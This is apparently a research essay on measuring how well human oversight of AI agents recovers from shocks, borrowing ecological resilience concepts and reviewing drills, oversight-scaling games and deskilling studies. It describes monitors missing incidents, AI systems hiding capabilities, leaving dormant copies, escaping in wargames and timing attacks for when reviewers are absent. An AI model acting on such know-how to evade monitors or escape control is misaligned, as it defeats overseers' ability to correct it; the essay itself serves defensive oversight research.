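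The method assumes that an open incident is as likely to end soon as any other that has lasted as long. This is reasonable if the incident is open only because it started recently, but wrong if the team has given up. An incident that people can no longer reverse should count as unresolved at every later date. If the office had abandoned its six-day case as hopeless, the share unresolved after day 10 would be 0.50 instead of 0.47. Any report should list the share of incidents that never recover separately, because they have no return time and a large number of them would be evidence about the basin edge.

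Survival analysis can include incidents that someone has noticed but not resolved, but not those that nobody has noticed. Anthropic missed the January incident in its July review because it had overlooked a set of test records with internet access. It found the incident in August while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Until then, the longest delay in the table was absent from the data. Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but Anthropic began the search by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misconduct. Incidents could also have gone unnoticed at OpenAI, where METR found gaps in the coverage of the company's internal monitoring. METR reported those gaps on 22 October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal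 Agent Monitoring Systems*.

Late discoveries also make recent months look better than they were. A list published in early October can include a September incident that the company found in two days, but not one that takes two months to find. A fairer comparison would count only the incidents found within sixty days of onset, and would wait sixty days after each month ends before judging it. This removes the advantage of recent months, but it doesn't show how many incidents are never found.

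### Drills

Drills avoid that problem because the organisers know how many faults they planted and when. If they plant twenty and the team finds fifteen, the calculation still includes the other five as undetected. Each drill is a small, deliberate disturbance, like those that biologists applied to their cyanobacteria. Software companies already run similar tests. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off working servers at random, so that its engineers have to design services that survive the loss.

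A shutdown drill for AI agents could start with an unannounced order to stop one of them. Testers would record the time until the last action by that agent or any agent it had started, and the time until the agent was working again under normal supervision. This measures containment and restoration but not detection. To measure detection and decision times, testers could have a harmless test agent attempt a forbidden action against a dummy target. In a rollback drill, they could corrupt a copy of the office's records, ask staff to restore it from backup, and compare the result with the original.

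Drills should include false alerts as well as real ones, because a team that stops every agent at the first alert would score perfectly on speed but be useless in practice. A team that expects most alerts to be false, however, may repeat OpenAI's decision of 27 June.

The closest published practice tests barriers more than people. Anthropic asks outside organisations that run its hacking tests to first have the model try to break out of the test environment, without internet access and under close human supervision. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic has also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its past incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because Claude's reasoning led the monitor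 to treat the environment as simulated. Testing with an agent that wrote candidly about its actions would therefore overstate how quickly these monitors detect problems.

A drill can also measure return time as ecologists define it. In the slower version of the office, where the response strength k is 0.3 and the growth rate a is 0.1, the organisers could plant fifteen faulty records and count how many remain each hour. The return time is the time until five or six are left. For safety, the organisers would have to stop agents from copying the planted faults. Those faults would then disappear at rate k, giving a return time of 1/k, or 3.3 hours, whereas real faults spread and have a return time of 1/(k − a), or 5 hours. The organisers could correct for the difference if they had estimated a from past incidents.

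Estimating average recovery time precisely requires many drills. If recovery times vary as much as an exponential distribution implies, the standard error of their average over n drills is the average divided by √n. Twenty-five drills would therefore give a standard error of about 20% of the average. A team that held one drill a week would need nearly six months to complete them, and its models and tools would probably change in that time.

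Fifteen faults are also too few to strain the reviewers. If three-quarters of the reviewers left, the drill would still give a recovery time of 3.3 hours, even though oversight would be much closer to the point where it could no longer recover.

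## How could the largest shock that oversight can absorb be measured?

A drill would reveal the missing reviewers only if the organisers planted enough faults to keep everyone busy. A drill that large could end in failure, so they would first have to define failure. In the office's equation, failure begins at the basin edge, where faults multiply as fast as people can correct them. Nobody has such an equation for a real organisation, so a drill needs a threshold for failure that observers can recognise.

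### Where the edge lies

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, sorts catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Extremely costly incidents call for plans to contain the AI system, remove the threat and recover. No such plan helps when recovery is impossible, so people have to prevent those incidents. Gruetzemacher sometimes uses "resilience" for measures that turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones. In ecological terms, these measures widen the basin. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless people regularly renewed an authorisation that the hardware enforces.

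Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes by how much people must switch off. In Class 0, the measures affect at most a single data centre. In Class 1, they restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could itself be catastrophic. The boundaries are blurry, but Class 1 begins roughly where a developer can no longer end an incident alone.

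In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate incidents on two scales. Severity is how many people an incident affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any harmful process it has already started, but not how hard it is to repair the damage already done. They call an incident a "deviation" if it does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

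Persistence is a better guide to the basin edge than severity, because an incident can do enormous damage and still end with people back in charge. For the playbook, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and could estimate the economic cost of 12. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a severe incident that people could stop quickly, or a mild one that they couldn't stop at all. The least expensive of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, far above their $1.4 billion threshold between deviations and bounded loss of control. Their scenarios therefore give little help in finding the edge of a single company's oversight.

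For an exercise, the edge could be the point past which a named team lacks the means or the authority to restore oversight. Means include working tools, access to the systems and enough skilled staff. Authority requires someone who can be reached and is entitled and willing to order a response. Observers could tell that the team had crossed this edge if faults kept increasing with everyone at work, if nobody could revoke an agent's access, or if the team had to call for outside help. This definition is a proposal and doesn't come from either framework.

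Willingness belongs in the definition because people may know that they should switch a system off and still not do it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, attributes this to dependence on the system. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to order drastic shutdowns more readily if society is prepared for the harm those shutdowns cause. Two companies with identical engineers and off switches could therefore have different edges, because one of them depends so heavily on its system that it won't use the switch.

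Each level of control has its own limit on the shock it can absorb, so a test result applies only to the group tested. The office's reviewers have passed their limit when they need help from the rest of the company, and the company has passed its limit when it needs help from the government.

### If there is no edge

Oversight might get worse as shocks get larger without ever reaching a point of no return. Ecologists disagree about how common such thresholds are, even in ecosystems, for which they developed the idea. One group combined 36 meta-analyses, with 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased, but only three showed the pattern expected if a new kind of response appeared above a threshold. None had responses that formed two separate clusters, as they might if the ecosystems had two regimes.

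*Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* contrasts this result with the many single studies that do report thresholds. It suggests that scientists disagree partly because some study whole regions and others single sites, and some look for patterns and others for mechanisms. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term records such as sediments, reports several past cases in which ecosystems reorganised. The ecologists who did the pooled analysis also found in simulations that moderate noise was enough to hide real thresholds.

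Pooling data from several teams can hide thresholds even without noise. Suppose ten oversight teams each fail abruptly, the first at 10 simultaneous faults, the second at 20, and so on up to 100. In the combined data, the share of teams that fail rises steadily with the number of faults, so each team's sharp limit is not visible. Incident statistics from a whole industry could mislead in the same way, which is a reason to test one team at a time.

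An organisation can also measure how large a shock its team tolerates even if it hasn't settled whether there are two regimes. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* mentions bulletproof vests, whose users want to know the greatest bullet energy the vest will stop. The equivalent for oversight would be the largest shock of a given kind after which a given team can restore oversight within a set time and without outside help.

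Without evidence of a second regime, however, a failed test may show only that the team was slow. In the office example, assume that no new faults arrive from outside, the reviewers respond strongly (k = 2.1) and they can correct 20 faults an hour. If faults don't spread, the team can bring a backlog of about 490 under control in 24 hours and one of about 970 in 48 hours. The tolerance roughly doubles with the deadline because there is no edge. If each fault produces another every ten hours, the team can handle a backlog of 183 in 24 hours and 198 in 48 hours. Doubling the deadline then hardly helps, because the edge is at 200. Organisers of an exercise could make the same comparison by checking whether teams that missed the deadline recover when given more time.

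Unless a second regime has been shown to exist, nobody can tell from a tolerance figure whether oversight would stay broken after the cause had gone, or whether a shock slightly above the limit would do slightly more damage or be disastrous. There is also no reason to expect recovery from small upsets to slow down beforehand as a warning.

### Kinds of shock

At least five kinds of shock seem worth testing. The table shows how organisers could increase each one and what it would change in the office's equation. In that equation, x is the backlog, a is the rate at which faults spread, k is the strength of the response and c is the most that the team can correct in an hour.

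| Shock | How to increase it | Main effect in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous incidents | Plant more faults at once | Raises x |
| Speed | Let agents work, and copy faults, faster | Raises a |
| Jump in AI capability | Use a stronger model as the test agent | Raises a, or lowers k if faults are harder to notice |
| Loss of a safeguard | Switch off a monitor or an access limit | Lowers k or raises a |
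| Loss of a provider or key staff | Remove a tool or some reviewers for longer | Lowers c |

Barrett and colleagues explain why speed and capability should be tested separately. If an AI system acts faster than its human controllers can react, they have to predict what it will do, and their predictions may be poor. If they underestimate its abilities, perhaps because it hid them during testing, their safeguards will suit a weaker system, and the shock will occur unnoticed on the day they deploy the AI.

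Planting faults pushes the office towards its edge, whereas the other shocks mostly change how quickly people can correct faults or how quickly faults spread. The effect of these other shocks depends on how long they last as well as how large they are, as in the experiment where a database survived nine seconds with little processing power but not ten. With ten new faults an hour, as before, the office has a normal backlog of 5 and can absorb just under 95 more before it reaches its edge at 100. If half the reviewers leave, the rest can correct only ten faults an hour, which is enough to offset the new faults but not those that spread from the backlog. The backlog then grows by about a tenth every hour and reaches 100 after 30 hours. The office can therefore recover if the reviewers return after a day, but not if they are away for a day and a half.

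### A graded exercise

The organisers could first copy the office's records and tools into an offline environment and add test agents that they can stop at any time. Unlike in the small drill, the planted faults must be able to spread inside the copy, because otherwise there would be no limit to find. The organisers would plant ten faults in the first round, then twenty, then forty, and let the team recover fully between rounds. In each round they would record how long oversight took to recover, the backlog every few minutes, how many reviewers were busy and whether anyone asked for help. They would then return to ten faults and increase a different kind of shock.

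In a sealed copy, the team could fail without doing much harm. But the most realistic exercises use staff and tools that are also needed for real work, so the organisers should stop those exercises earlier. They could end a round if the backlog had risen for an hour while every reviewer was busy, or if recovery had already taken half the permitted time.

Organisers can estimate the edge even if they stop the exercise early. With ten new faults arriving every hour, the office's backlog falls by eight an hour when it stands at 20 and by six an hour when it stands at 40. A straight line through these two rates reaches zero at a backlog of 100, so the organisers can estimate that the edge is at 100 without planting more than forty faults.

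A real team may not follow a straight line, because people get tired and some feedbacks begin only under heavy load, as retries did in the database experiment. A report on the exercise should therefore give the largest shock the team actually absorbed separately from the estimated edge.

The organisers would also have to repeat each round, because luck affects the result. If a team recovers in all ten rounds, its true chance of failure could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Few organisations could hold so many exercises for a single size of shock, and a team that did would learn from the early rounds, so the later rounds would test a more practised team.

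Authority is harder to test than skill, because ordering a shutdown is easy when nothing would be lost. A test could have the responsible manager switch off a real, revenue-earning service for an hour. It could also make the usual decision-maker unreachable and check whether the deputy gives the order.

The organisers also need to check that a recovery is genuine. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts people back where they started, and that an adversarial AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. In an exercise, the organisers could hide an inactive copy of a test agent and count the recovery only if the team found the copy before restoring normal access.

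### Combined shocks

Testing one kind of shock at a time can make oversight look much safer than it is. The office can absorb either thirty extra faults or ten and a half hours with half the reviewers away, but not both together. With both, the backlog starts at 35, grows by about a tenth every hour, and has just passed 100 when the missing reviewers return. Yet each shock is only about a third of the largest of its kind that the office could absorb alone. Barrett and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that losses of control frequently involve several weaknesses at once.

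If the organisers tried four sizes of each of the five shocks, there would be 1,024 combinations. They could test a few with people, starting with pairs that are likely to occur together, such as a new model and a monitor that doesn't yet work with it. They would need a simulation for the rest, fitted to the recovery times from the exercise and checked against some combinations left out of the fitting.

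They could use a simulation to estimate basin stability, the probability that the office recovers from a random shock within a stated range. If the office faces up to 100 extra faults, with every number equally likely, its basin stability is 0.95. If it instead loses half its reviewers for up to 24 hours, with every duration equally likely, its basin stability is 1. But if both shocks strike together and their sizes are independent, its basin stability is only 0.33, far below the 0.95 obtained by multiplying the two separate results.

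The smallest shock that defeats oversight is a different quantity, and finding it requires measuring faults and hours on a common scale. One option is to express each shock as a share of the amount that would defeat oversight by itself, then take the square root of the sum of the squared shares. On that scale, a combination of thirty faults and ten and a half hours measures 0.47, which is close to the smallest that defeats oversight. The choice of scale should reflect how hard each shock is to cause.

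*Stability threshold approach* includes a method for finding such points in a simulation. The search starts near the normal state and moves outwards in one direction until the system no longer returns, then locates the edge more precisely. It then moves along the edge, getting closer to the normal state with each step, until no nearby point is closer. That point may not be the closest on the whole edge, so the search has to be repeated from many starting places. The method also assumes that the edge is smooth. In the paper's simulated networks, the most dangerous push sometimes involved several parts at once.

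### When an AI system chooses the shock

High basin stability gives little assurance if an AI system trying to escape oversight can aim for the gaps, as it could in the flower-shaped basin. Such a system could also choose when to act. In the office example, a system able to plant thirty faults would be harmless on a normal day, but it could wait for a night when half the reviewers were away.

Random testing is especially poor at finding weaknesses of this kind when many things can vary. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* considers shocks that are slightly larger than the smallest fatal one and strike in a random direction. The share of them that defeat the system is roughly proportional to

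(q − σ)^((N − 1)/2),

where q is the size of the shock, σ is the size of the smallest fatal one and N is the number of variables. If there are 5 variables, halving the excess q − σ makes a fatal hit four times rarer. If there are 21, it makes a fatal hit about a thousand times rarer. Thousands of random trials could therefore all end in recovery while a carefully aimed shock of the same size would succeed.

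An organisation should therefore have a team of attackers, human or AI, search for the smallest shock that oversight cannot absorb. The attackers should know the staff rota, the monitoring rules and the results of earlier exercises, since a capable AI system inside the company might know them too. They should report how long they searched and what they were allowed to do along with their result, because better attackers might find a smaller shock.

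The random tests would still be useful for accidents. Stix and colleagues expect that loss of control could begin with a misaligned AI system, which pursues goals that people didn't intend, or with an ordinary malfunction. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial loss of control from accidental loss of control, such as when a group of AI agents interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

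### Evidence on capability gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of what happens to oversight when AI systems become more capable than their overseers. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. They measured the models' general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role.

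The table gives the success rates they predict when the strongest Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help identify the player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
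| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. In Debate, a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so its figure overstates its advantage over the others.

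In the Backdoor Code game, capability helped the attackers more than the Guards, but only because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. In Wargames, stronger Guards did better but stronger Houdinis did not, perhaps because all the models tried similar strategies.

Wargames is also the closest of the four to a loss-of-control exercise. It has five rounds, each representing a month. In each round, the AI and its monitor each submit a list of five actions, and another model narrates what happens. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of models. They point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The narrator's judgement also replaces real locks, logs and colleagues, so the 9.4% is weak evidence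 about any actual company.

The study has two further limitations as a measurement of ecological resilience. The Elo formula is a smooth curve, so the fitted results would show a gradual decline even if real oversight failed abruptly at some capability gap. Each game also ends in a win or a loss, so nobody can recover. The paper partly addresses repeated tests by defining a control half-life, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half, assuming any failure is permanent. If each test carried a 10% risk of failure, the half-life would be between six and seven tests.

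The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a simulated company network withstood attacks by an older OpenAI model but not by two newer ones. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching and a set-up error gave the attacker a head start. The defences were the same for every model, so a tolerance measured with the older one would have been out of date as soon as the newer ones existed. To measure oversight, organisers could repeat the exercise with each new model as the test agent, keeping the team, the tools and the planted faults the same. They should state which model they used, since a team that absorbed forty faults from one model's agents might be unable to absorb twenty from its successor's.

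## What narrows the margin while recovery still looks fast?

A stronger AI model can narrow the margin on the day it arrives. Four other changes take months or years and happen on the human side: overseers lose practice, they get more to review than they can read, the manual alternative to an AI system deteriorates, and the organisation becomes too dependent on the system to switch it off. The evidence on these slow variables is uneven. Researchers have measured a decline in human review at software companies. One study found that doctors' unaided performance fell after they began using AI, but later studies found no such fall. The deterioration of manual alternatives and the effects of dependence are still mostly conjecture.

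### Skill without the tool

People who rely on software to find faults get less practice at finding them alone. Suppose the office's reviewers respond strongly (k = 2.1) only because an AI tool flags faulty records for them, and that k would be 0.3 without it. With faults spreading at the same rate as before (a = 0.1), the return time is half an hour with the tool and 5 hours without it. If lack of practice lowers the unaided k to 0.2, the unaided return time doubles to 10 hours, and at 0.12 it reaches 50. Below 0.1, faults spread faster than the reviewers can find them, so without the tool the office could not recover from even one. The return time with the tool would stay at half an hour throughout, so people would see the decline only if they measured recovery with the tool switched off.

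The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

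Workload is a serious rival explanation, because busier doctors might miss more adenomas without having lost any skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study.

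A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't exclude a modest loss.

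Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues complicates that explanation. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). These doctors also worked with and without AI throughout, yet those who started with high detection rates kept improving in unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and in *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues urge caution about their result.

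A temporary loss would still matter for oversight. If a monitoring tool fails on an ordinary working day, its users have no time to recover their old habits, so they are more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. But none of these studies involved people overseeing AI agents. Doctors look for familiar kinds of growth in images, while an overseer may have to recognise misconduct nobody has seen before, in logs an agent may have tried to make look normal.

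In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice without it. In the same issue, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

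A suitable leading indicator for an oversight team would be the share of planted faults that people find with their AI tools off. Small exercises would reveal only large declines. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a team would need about 820 planted faults before the change and another 820 after it. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 before and 80 after.

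### More changes for each reviewer

Reviewers may run out of time even if they keep their skills. When a developer proposes a change to a program, a colleague normally reads it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The paper uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

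Output per active developer doubled among the 564 developers with at least three months of activity. The total number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share of changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
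| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

The company's overall speed was misleading about this. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of changes were completed, counted from the first saved version. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes on which a person had commented, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed careful human review. Something similar probably happened in the model of the Atlantic currents, where the median recovery time fell as the slowest cases dropped out of the sample. Completing a change isn't the same as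 recovering from a fault, but an oversight team could look faster for the same reason if it sent more of its alerts straight to automatic approval.

Reverts, in which developers undo a change they have already accepted, did not rise as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many more changes that visibly broke the product should have led to more reverts. Automated review may have caught routine errors as well as people did.

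A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that stay hidden, such as a security hole that nobody exploits for a year. Suppose 2% of changes contain an obvious fault, which developers always revert, and 0.1% contain a hidden one, which they never notice. If lighter review tripled the hidden share to 0.3%, the revert rate would still be 2%. With three times as many changes, about nine times as many hidden faults would enter the product each month. Average recovery time wouldn't reflect them either. To find out whether a steady revert rate means that changes are safe or that reviewers are missing faults, the company could plant subtle errors in test changes and compare how many its human and automated reviewers catch.

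Other data suggest that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detectable AI involvement and to 36% for changes made with AI. A company could therefore keep its review rate steady while its reviewers paid less attention. Some of the fall in comments may be harmless, for instance if automated tools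 now handle minor points of style.

The share of reviewer time already in use is a more direct indicator of the margin. Call it u. In the office, spare capacity is then (1 − u)c corrections an hour, and dividing it by the rate at which faults spread gives the margin:

(1 − u)c/a.

With c = 20 and a = 0.1, a team that uses 45% of its time has a margin of 110 faults. If its workload doubles, it uses 90% and the margin shrinks to 20. The return time is half an hour in both cases.

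This works only if u is the time a full review of everything would take, divided by the time available. Otherwise a team could improve its figure by skipping work. A value above 100% means the team is already letting work through unread. A manager would also need to measure how long careful reviews take, since reviewers under pressure may record the time they spent rather than the time they needed.

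### Fallbacks that nobody practises

When an AI system fails, people may have to do its work by hand. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that this fallback is a real control only if it has enough staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough to keep it usable. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" when the company has closed the manual process or let it decay, even if the company's plans still include it.

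In one of Shelby's examples, a financial firm's AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm is fairly safe as long as its call centre can take over. Since the assistant answers most of the questions, managers have a reason to cut the centre's staff, and each cut makes the firm more dependent on the assistant without affecting normal service. In another example, a firm replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then discards the rules, which leaves it with no fallback.

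These examples are hypothetical, and Shelby doesn't measure how quickly fallbacks decay. He and colleagues' study of one company is only suggestive. If the company's automated reviewers had failed in 2026, people would have had to comment on nearly twice as many changes just to get back to the earlier share of 39% of changes. The study doesn't show whether they could have.

Fast repairs can hide a weak fallback. Suppose an AI monitor screens 1,000 agent actions an hour, and a company must halt its agents once 2,000 actions are waiting. If staff can screen 600 an hour by hand, the queue grows by 400 an hour, so the agents can work for five hours without the monitor. If staff cuts reduce manual screening to 200 an hour, the agents can work for only two and a half hours. When outages last ten minutes, fewer than 150 actions are waiting at the end of each one in either case, and the log records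 a ten-minute recovery. Quick repairs may also deprive staff of practice at screening by hand, much as steady grazing deprived Holling's drought-resistant grasses of the bursts of heavy grazing that had maintained them.

How long a service can run by hand is therefore a useful leading indicator. Managers should measure it by switching off the AI and having the staff who would be on duty take over, ideally for longer than the usual outage. Estimating it from the staffing plan would mean assuming that these staff can do the work without the AI, which is what the exercise is meant to test.

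An organisation must also know when to use its fallback. Shelby points out that an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so a monitor that checks only whether the system is running won't detect the problem. Nobody then starts timing a recovery. Shelby recommends testing the system regularly on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure.

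### Needing the system too much to stop it

An organisation can become more reluctant to switch off a system as it comes to depend on it more. Suppose a week without agents would cost the invented company $50,000 this year but $600,000 in three years, because it will have moved more of its business onto them. If a fault threatened $300,000 of damage, the directors would probably order a shutdown this year, but in three years they might let the agents run. Engineers would still stop a single agent in four minutes, so drill results would not change.

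Dependence also makes it more expensive to regain control after a serious failure, even if the agents behave no worse than before. This matters under a definition of loss of control that depends on whether regaining it is "extremely costly". The example is conjecture, but a company can measure its own dependence. A suitable leading indicator would be the expected loss from a week without AI, as a share of that week's revenue. Finance staff could estimate it every quarter and check the estimate by switching off one service at a time.

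Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the concern about dependence to whole societies. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have a reason to consider people's interests. That reason weakens as AI replaces people in these roles. As Chin and colleagues summarize the argument, the economy, culture and states could each drift away from human preferences until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each automated service could keep working well, and there might never be a single incident from which to measure recovery time.

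Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that influence depends on being economically useful. Many do no paid work, but they keep their votes, property and legal rights, and governments take their wishes seriously. Citizens could use the same rights to tax AI companies or limit what AI may decide. However, pensioners live in societies that still need most other adults to work, and a government that no longer needed anyone's labour might find those rights easier to ignore. No modern society has yet run almost entirely without human work, so nobody has tested whether laws and elections alone can protect people's influence under those conditions.

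Chin and colleagues also mention Lee's (2021) more sweeping objection that people can't lose control of AI because they never had it. This objection is weaker if control comes in degrees, as Chin and colleagues believe, because people with partial control can still lose some of it.

For a state, the closest equivalent to the company's indicator would be the share of public revenue that comes from taxing people's work. Tracking this share would show whether governments were coming to need people's work less, which is the first step in the argument. A falling share wouldn't prove that citizens had lost influence, since a government could tax AI profits and spend the money as voters wished.

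## Should effort go into faster recovery or a wider margin?

An organisation can make its oversight more secure by recovering faster, moving the basin edge outwards, or keeping its everyday work further from the edge. Monitoring, automatic stops and rollback speed up recovery. Spare reviewers, independent safeguards, hardened infrastructure and fallbacks that staff practise move the edge outwards. Limits on how many AI agents run, or on how capable they are, keep the system further from it. Some measures do more than one of these. In the invented office, an automatic stop that prevents agents from copying records speeds up recovery and also removes the edge while it lasts, because faults no longer cause further faults.

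### When one shock follows another

The case for faster recovery is strongest when shocks repeat, because a system that hasn't recovered from one shock is closer to the threshold when the next arrives. Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, model this as alternating kicks and flows. A kick is a sudden push of a fixed size, and a flow is the system's own recovery until the next kick. The resilience boundary is a curve showing the largest kick the system can keep absorbing for each gap between kicks. That size approaches the distance to threshold when the gaps are very long but is smaller when they are shorter, so the distance to threshold overstates resilience to repeated shocks.

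The main example is a fishery with a normal stock of 100 kilotonnes, which collapses if the stock falls below 20. If boats take 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock settles into a cycle between about 73 and 85. If they take 40 every ten months, the stock collapses, even though the average catch is the same and each harvest is only half the distance from the normal stock to the threshold. Even the sustainable pattern uses up much of the margin. An unfished stock could lose almost 80 kilotonnes and recover, but under the quarterly harvest an extra loss of 35 would cause a collapse if the harvests continued.

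Meyer and colleagues also compare two fisheries that have the same threshold and the same return time. One grows faster at every stock level between the threshold and the normal stock, so it can withstand larger harvests. Return time doesn't reflect this difference because it measures recovery only near the normal stock.

The same effect can occur in the office. As before, the reviewers respond strongly (k = 2.1) and can correct 20 faults an hour. The edge is still at 200 when no faults arrive between shocks. Shocks of 100 faults arrive at regular intervals.

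| Shock | Backlog just after it, 8 hours apart | Backlog just after it, 6 hours apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 118 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 100 | 209 |

With eight hours between shocks, the reviewers clear nearly everything each time and could carry on indefinitely. With six, they have 18 faults left when the second shock arrives, 50 at the third and 109 at the fourth, which pushes the office past its tipping point.

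A team with the same capacity but a weaker response (k = 0.3) would fail on the fifth shock even with eight-hour gaps. It needs about 10.4 hours between shocks, while the faster team needs about 7.3. Speed can therefore decide whether the office survives, even though both teams lose control beyond the same point, 200 faults. But no response would be strong enough for six-hour gaps, because a team that can correct only 20 faults an hour needs nearly seven hours to clear 100 spreading ones, however promptly it reacts. Raising its capacity to 24 an hour would let it survive those gaps.

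There is also a point beyond which extra speed stops helping. Schultz and colleagues define the independence time as the gap after which a system has probably returned so close to normal that the last shock barely affects how it copes with the next. In their example of a driven pendulum, any single shock is survivable, so basin stability is 1, but shocks in quick succession still push the pendulum out of its basin. If shocks come further apart than the independence time, the probability of staying in the basin through n of them is at least

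(β − δ − ε)ⁿ,

where β is the basin stability, and δ and ε are small allowances for returning late and for not returning quite all the way.

After a shock of 100 faults, the office's faster team takes about seven and a half hours to get down to one fault, and the slower team takes about 24. If such shocks came once a week, the office's chance of survival would depend almost entirely on basin stability and hardly at all on which team it used. A system with a 99% chance of surviving each shock has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Raising the chance for each shock to 99.9% raises the chance of surviving a hundred to 90%.

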